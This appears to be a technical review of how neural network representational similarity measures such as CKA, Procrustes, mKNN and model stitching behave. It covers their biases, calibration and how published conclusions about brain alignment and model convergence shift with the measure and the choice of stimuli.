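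In the most direct experiment, they stitched a network to itself. The stitching map between the two parts started as the identity, so it did not affect accuracy. They then trained the map to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it while keeping the network's outputs right. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. By comparison, when they stitched different ResNets together, CKA between the mapped activations and the second network's own activations averaged 0.92. Davari and colleagues made a similar point by retraining layers to manipulate CKA maps.

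CKA weights directions by variance, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose a layer has activations [a 0.1b] and the next layer reads only a, the dog-car unit. Multiplying the other unit by 1,000 gives [a 100b]. The output stays the same, but linear CKA between the two versions is 0.01.

CKA can also overstate how similar two layers are in function. A layer's activations and a rotated copy of them have a CKA of 1, but the next layer can't use the rotated copy unless a map undoes the rotation. Csiszárik and colleagues also found that, when they limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, choosing those dimensions by task loss gave higher accuracy than choosing them by variance. Variance is therefore an imperfect measure of how much a dimension matters to the later layers, which weakens the case for weighting by it.

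Stitching is not a neutral standard, though. A freely trained linear map can undo any invertible linear map of the front network's activations, so stitched accuracy has roughly the same invariance as CCA. It also depends only on the information that the task requires.

#### Networks that rely on different cues

That last property can make very different networks look alike. Suppose every training image shows a red square or a blue circle, and one network learns to use colour while the other learns to use shape. A map can translate "red" into "square", so the stitched network will be accurate on these images. Smith and co-workers demonstrated this kind of misleading match in 2025.

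Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) propose a remedy in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front network's activations at the cut nearly match those for the real image. They train the map on these artificial inputs, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

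In the example, an artificial input for a red square would be red but need not contain a square. The colour network responds to it as it does to the original, but the shape network's response no longer indicates a square, so the map has no consistent translation to learn. If both networks ignored the same differences, the artificial inputs would work as well as the real ones.

Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this removes much of the false similarity between networks trained on different cues. They also find that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) are less similar to ordinary networks than standard stitching had suggested. They tested only ResNet-18 classifiers with ten classes, and they note that they had no objective standard for what counts as meaningful similarity. The artificial inputs may also be unlike anything either network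 has seen, so networks that disagree on them may still agree on normal images.

### Which behaviour should decide

In BERT, CKA would fail the accuracy test, with a correlation of −0.06, but pass the output test, with a correlation of 0.48. Both tests used the same models and activations.

Accuracy is a poor summary of behaviour when models differ only in their seed. Two classifiers that are both 90% accurate have an accuracy difference of zero, but they can give different answers on up to 20% of inputs. The accuracy difference is also noisy. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of 1,000 test examples, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, which may be as large as the real differences between seeds. Output agreement avoids both problems, so it deserves more weight than accuracy in ReSi's results.

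It still covers only the inputs tested. In the example of red squares and blue circles, the colour and shape networks agree on every training image but disagree on a blue square. For a study of robustness, that disagreement matters most, but whether it matters for a study of how networks solve the original task is debatable.

Existing tests can't isolate the effect of the invariance class because the measures they compare differ in several ways at once. A better experiment would keep the formula fixed and vary only the invariance class. The partly whitened distances of Williams and colleagues allow this because one parameter, α, takes them from ignoring only rotations to ignoring all invertible linear maps. Restricting the rotations to permutations would also cover unit matching.

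The experiment would need perhaps a hundred networks per architecture, many more stimuli than units, and a standard scale for the activations. For each α, it would measure how well distance predicts disagreement on individual outputs, separately for ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs. Splitting the inputs in half would show how reliably disagreement can be measured, which limits how high any correlation could be. The researchers would choose α on some architectures and test it on others. If the same α predicted best everywhere, that would be evidence for preferring one invariance class. No single class would be best in general if the best α changed with the architecture or the kind of input, as the ReSi results suggest it might.

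## Published conclusions that changed with the measure

Reporting CKA as an angle changes the numbers but not how pairs of networks rank by similarity. Replacing CKA with Procrustes distance can change the ranking too. Even then, a study's conclusion may hold, for instance if the claim is only that trained networks resemble a brain area more than untrained ones do. Published disputes involve changes in numbers, rankings and conclusions, and the invariance class isn't always the cause.

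### Which networks resemble the brain

Neuroscientists often train networks on different tasks, find the network that best matches their recordings, and infer from its task what the brain area computes. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) stresses how much this inference depends on the measure, since a measure that ranks a different network first would lead to a different account of the brain area. In *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (2024), Soni, Srivastava and colleagues found that measures rank models inconsistently.

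One such conclusion is that more accurate image classifiers are more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews earlier answers and adds one from a new measure, which compares two systems only along the dimensions that matter for the task:

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-Score | Brain benchmarks | Rises with ImageNet accuracy, then levels off |
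| RSA | Human similarity judgments | No significant gain from scale or architecture |
| RSA | Human brain activity | Falls as models become more complex |
| Decision variable correlation | Monkey visual cortex | Falls as ImageNet accuracy rises |

These conclusions contradict one another, but the studies used different models and data as well as different measures. A larger or more complex model also isn't always more accurate.

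The direction of the comparison probably contributes. Brain-Score has relied on regression from network to brain. Williams warns in The Transmitter against treating such predictions as similarity, because a network may predict recordings well even when the recordings can't predict the network. A larger network may contain all of a brain area's signals plus many others, which RSA penalises but regression doesn't.

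Cloos and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying several measures to the same networks and recordings. They trained recurrent networks with three architectures and three nonlinearities, then compared them with recordings from two frontal areas of monkeys that had to attend to either colour or motion. The networks' ranking depended on the measure. They also computed two baselines by comparing altered versions of the recordings with the originals. Judged against these baselines, most networks were good matches under some measures but not others, so a researcher could have accepted or rejected the same networks as models of these areas.

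A fixed threshold for a good score doesn't work across measures or datasets. Cloos and colleagues optimised artificial data to score highly on each measure, and noted the score at which a decoder trained on those data had covered 90% of the distance between chance and its accuracy on the real recordings. For the prefrontal recordings, this score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. With angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recordings, but the other frontal area required more than 0.8.

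Some of this spread is only a difference in scale. The six measures include both CKA and its arccosine, and both Procrustes similarity and its arccosine, with the angles rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match. If 90° maps to 0, a Procrustes similarity of 0.71 becomes 0.5. The two measures in each pair always rank networks identically, so the six measures can produce at most four different rankings.

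The rest of the spread reflects what each measure weights most heavily, which for CKA is the largest components. Regression without regularisation or cross-validation could also give a high score to data that lacked the task signal, and adding both didn't always prevent this.

Decoding accuracy is also an imperfect standard, because some of the artificial data allowed better decoding than the recordings they imitated. Cloos and colleagues suspected that the optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the small components from the recordings didn't reproduce the effect.

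### When few stimuli inflate CKA

Brain recordings often have far more voxels than stimuli, which makes the ordinary estimate of CKA too high. Suppose two layers are independent and their units have mean zero and variance one. In a sample of n stimuli, the covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is typically about 1/√(n − 1) in size, positive or negative. Linear HSIC adds up the squares, so these chance covariances can't cancel. With d_X and d_Y units, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the expected total as

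```
d_X · d_Y / (n − 1)
```

An approximation that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, take from earlier work gives the resulting CKA for random data. If both layers have d units, it simplifies to

```
linear CKA  ≈  d / (d + n + 1)
```

With 1,024 stimuli, two unrelated layers score about 0.16 if they have 192 units, 0.50 if they have 1,024, and 0.89 if they have 8,192.

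Murphy and colleagues show how this bias can produce a false finding. They compared two convolutional networks with brain scans of three people viewing 720 images and with MEG recordings of three people viewing 1,854. They repeated the analysis after shuffling the brain responses across images, and again after replacing the responses with random numbers.

Ordinary CKA between each network and the brain data rose from early to late layers, even after shuffling. For the scans, it was slightly higher with the correct order than with the shuffled one, and for MEG the two values were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled and random data, slightly positive for the correctly ordered scans, and showed no alignment for MEG. Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have concluded that both networks matched the MEG responses and that later layers matched them better.

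The kernel and the invariance class were the same throughout, so only the estimator changed the conclusion. The layer comparison used 39 MEG sensors at the back of the head, averaged over 50 milliseconds, so the result doesn't show that the networks are unrelated to MEG signals in general.

### Whether large models converge

The same bias became central to a dispute about much larger models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of other visual tasks were more alike than those that did poorly. Huh and colleagues also compared vision and language models on Wikipedia images and their captions, treating each image-caption pair as one stimulus. Language models that predicted text better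 were more similar to vision models.

Their main measure was *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*, or mKNN. For each stimulus i, let N_X(i) and N_Y(i) be the sets of its k nearest neighbours in the two networks. Then

```
mKNN(X, Y)  =  average over i of  |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k
```

If two networks share 5 of a stimulus's 10 neighbours, that stimulus contributes 0.5. The Jaccard similarity in the ReSi benchmark would give 5/15, or 0.33.

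mKNN and CKA can disagree almost completely. Replace each picture in the four-stimulus example with two nearly identical copies, and compare [a 0.1b] with [0.1a b]. Each copy is its twin's nearest neighbour in both networks, so mKNN is 1 for k = 1. But the first network mainly separates dogs from cars and the second mainly separates photographs from drawings, so linear CKA is 0.02. With k = 3, mKNN drops to 1/3, because the next two neighbours show the same kind of object in the first network and have the same style in the second. The choice of k therefore determines how local the measure is.

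#### Calibration against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues argue that two features of larger models raise similarity scores even without convergence. Larger models have wider layers, which inflates CKA when the number of stimuli stays fixed. They also tend to have more layers, and studies often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, so larger models have more chances of a high score.

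The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), regardless of width. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 stimuli, it is about 0.01 for a single pair of layers.

The number of layers probably matters less than the width. Gröger and colleagues prove that for M pairs of layers, the inflation from taking the maximum is at most proportional to √(log M). Increasing M from 144 to 768 raises this limit by only 16%.

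Their correction, *null calibration*, works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the stimuli in one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and compute the maximum again.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report the calibrated score:

```
s_cal  =  max( 0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ) )
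```

Calibration can change a ranking. Suppose a pair of narrow models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a pair of wide models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.20, so the narrow pair now ranks higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated with the language models' performance ranking. CKNNA is a version of CKA restricted to neighbouring stimuli.

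| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

They conclude that models converge on which stimuli are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They say the CKA trend "largely disappears", which is somewhat strong for a correlation of 0.45. Their calibration for CKA closely matched an existing analytical bias correction, so the procedure itself is less likely to have removed a real trend.

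The main evidence from Huh and colleagues still holds because it used mKNN. Their abstract also makes a broader claim, that vision and language models measure distances between data points more similarly as they get larger. That claim has much less support, and mKNN can't establish it because neighbours can stay the same while distances change.

Gröger and colleagues also found no alignment under small-bandwidth RBF CKA after calibration, and concluded that even local distances differ between the models. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion because they used 1,024 stimuli, and narrow kernels need many close neighbours to give stable scores.

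#### Structure or geometry

You and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once. mKNN is local and uses only the identity of neighbours, while CKA is global and uses the sizes of similarities. They therefore built a measure meant to be global but to ignore sizes. It finds the *minimum spanning tree* of each network, the set of n − 1 links with the smallest total length that connects all stimuli, and counts the shared links:

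```
skeleton overlap  =  (number of links in both trees) / (n − 1)
```

After null calibration, all 204 model pairs overlapped significantly on both this measure and mKNN. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs, and both generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, provided the measure doesn't also require distances to agree.

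The tree is less global than this suggests. If no distances tie, it always includes the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. Two stimuli can share such a link only if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least n/2 of the tree's n − 1 links, more than half, are nearest-neighbour links. A high correlation with mKNN is therefore expected. A rank comparison of long distances, with the same calibration, would be a stronger test.

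The results on magnitude are more informative. At the most tolerant setting of the distance weights, the scores kept 85.6% of their original value for neighbours and 83.0% for the tree. At the next setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, they kept 39.2% and 34.9%. These figures suggest that the lengths of shared links typically differ by roughly 10 to 20%. Distances in high-dimensional data are often similar anyway, so whether this is good agreement depends on how much the distances vary overall.

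A monotone link probably doesn't explain why stricter weights flattened the rise with model size, because Shi and colleagues found that such links accounted for almost none of the mismatch they measured between vision and language models.

### Noise in the training data

Models also differ in the data behind them, which can change their similarity under any measure. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on independent noisy samples of the same task. For a two-layer linear network, they derived the correlation ρ between the input directions that two such networks learn. With α as the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR as the signal-to-noise ratio of the training targets,

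```
ρ  =  SNR / ( SNR + 1/(α − 1) )         if α > 1
ρ  =  α · SNR / ( SNR + 1/(1 − α) )     if α < 1
```

For an SNR of 4, ρ is 0.33 at α = 0.5, falls towards 0 as α approaches 1, and reaches 0.80 at α = 2. More training data can therefore make networks less alike before making them more alike. Nonlinear networks, including classifiers of real data, showed the same pattern. Better generalisation didn't always come with greater similarity.

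Training noise could confound a comparison between model families trained on different amounts or qualities of data. It doesn't explain why two measures disagree about the same pair of models, because both are computed from the same activations, which the noise has already affected. Umar and Laio used a single measure, based on neighbour ranks, so their experiments can't show whether noise affects CKA and CCA differently.

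### A grouping that held across measures

In one large study, switching between CKA and a CCA-based measure made little difference. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. They used 30 random seeds for every combination of four architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation.

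Under SVCCA, the networks grouped by architecture and by nonlinearity. CKA gave similar groups, so the grouping doesn't depend on whether the measure weights directions by variance.

The tasks may help explain the agreement. In one task, each network had to remember the last nonzero value, either 1 or −1, of each of three inputs. The activity roughly traced the corners of a three-dimensional cube. If the three main directions have similar variance, weighting them by variance changes little.

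But neither measure supports the conclusion that the architectures solve the task in different ways. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also looked for *fixed points*, states in which a network's activity stays constant or changes very slowly. In the memory task, a representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered values, and unstable ones that directed activity towards the stable ones. They made a graph of which fixed points lead to which in each network, and the graphs were very similar across all architectures.

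SVCCA and CKA could rate a trained and an untrained network of the same type as more similar than two trained networks of different types. Both measures detected real differences in geometry, but these reflected the architecture more than the computation. Agreement between two geometric measures doesn't rule out that both mainly reflect architecture. The fixed-point comparison may slightly overstate universality because it excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10% of the total.

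### Which stimuli go into the comparison

In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) argue that the choice of stimuli affects conclusions more than the choice of measure. They studied vowels because phoneticians already know how vowels should be arranged. Two vocal tract resonances, measured from the recording, place every vowel on a plane, and the distances on that plane provide a reference that doesn't depend on any of the models.

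The study compared this reference with 27 representations in 15 languages. These included pretrained speech and audio models, simple spectral features that involve no learning, and untrained networks. Each row of a representation was the average for one vowel category, and the default measure was RSA with Spearman's correlation. To compare measures, the study used a scale on which the median untrained network is 0% and a perfect match is 100%.

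| Measure | Lead of pretrained models over spectral features | Lead on the common scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | 0.0467 | 9.4% |
| Linear CKA | 0.0289 | 8.7% |
| Procrustes | 0.0117 | 6.7% |

The raw lead is four times as large under RSA as under Procrustes, but most of that difference disappears on the common scale. All three measures support the same conclusion and rank the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Without the untrained and other control networks, the correlations fall to between 0.78 and 0.91, so the rankings differ more among the models that researchers would want to compare.

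Khaous and Wisniewski then kept RSA and varied the vowels. They drew 500 random sets at each of several sizes from the 28 English vowel categories and computed one pretrained model's lead in RSA score over one set of spectral features. The average lead barely changed with the number of vowels, from about 0.055 with five to 0.059 with all 28. But the leads from two random sets of five differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the average lead.

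The table shows how much each of several choices changed the pretrained models' lead on the common scale, with 95% intervals.

| Choice | Change in the lead |
| --- | --- |
| Which 14 English vowels (25th against 75th percentile of random sets) | 10.7% (9.5 to 12.1) |
| Keeping all recordings of a vowel or dropping those under 100 milliseconds | 8.6% (−4.1 to 21.1) |
| Using 28 English categories or merging them into 12 | 8.3% (−7.9 to 16.6) |
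| Euclidean or cosine distance for the reference | 7.2% (−5.4 to 16.5) |
| Best layer or a fixed relative depth | −4.9% (−12.0 to −0.8) |
| Mean or median within each vowel | 0.8% (−2.5 to 4.0) |

The first row shows the spread over many random sets in one language, while most other rows average a single change over 15 languages, so the first row isn't directly comparable with them. Khaous and Wisniewski acknowledge that the intervals measure different kinds of uncertainty.

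The rankings are also a reason to qualify the paper's title. The next table covers English only and leaves out the control networks. It shows how closely the ranking of 16 representations after each change matched the ranking before it.

| Change | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Another random set of 20 vowels | 0.92 |
| Another random set of 14 vowels | 0.84 |
| Procrustes instead of RSA | 0.64 |
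| Another random set of 5 vowels | 0.31 |

Changing the measure often altered the ranking of the models more than changing the vowels did, except in very small vowel sets. Such sets occur in practice, since some languages in the study, including Spanish, have only five vowel categories. Changing the vowels had a larger effect on the size of the lead.

With five vowels, RSA compares only ten distances, so large variation is unsurprising. Part of the improvement with larger sets comes from overlap, because any two sets of 20 drawn from 28 vowels share at least 12.

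Other choices favoured some models over others. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. It also reduced the lead of a strong pretrained model over its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224. Reporting each model's best layer favoured deep models, which have many layers to choose from, over spectral features, which have one. Khaous and Wisniewski attribute 46% of the typical reported margin to this selection. Null calibration corrects for the same effect when it shuffles before taking the maximum.

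This argument applies most directly to studies that average stimuli into a few categories. If a study uses thousands of randomly sampled images, resampling them will show how much the result depends on the choice of images. But a dozen hand-picked vowel categories aren't a random sample, so readers need to know which ones the researchers used.
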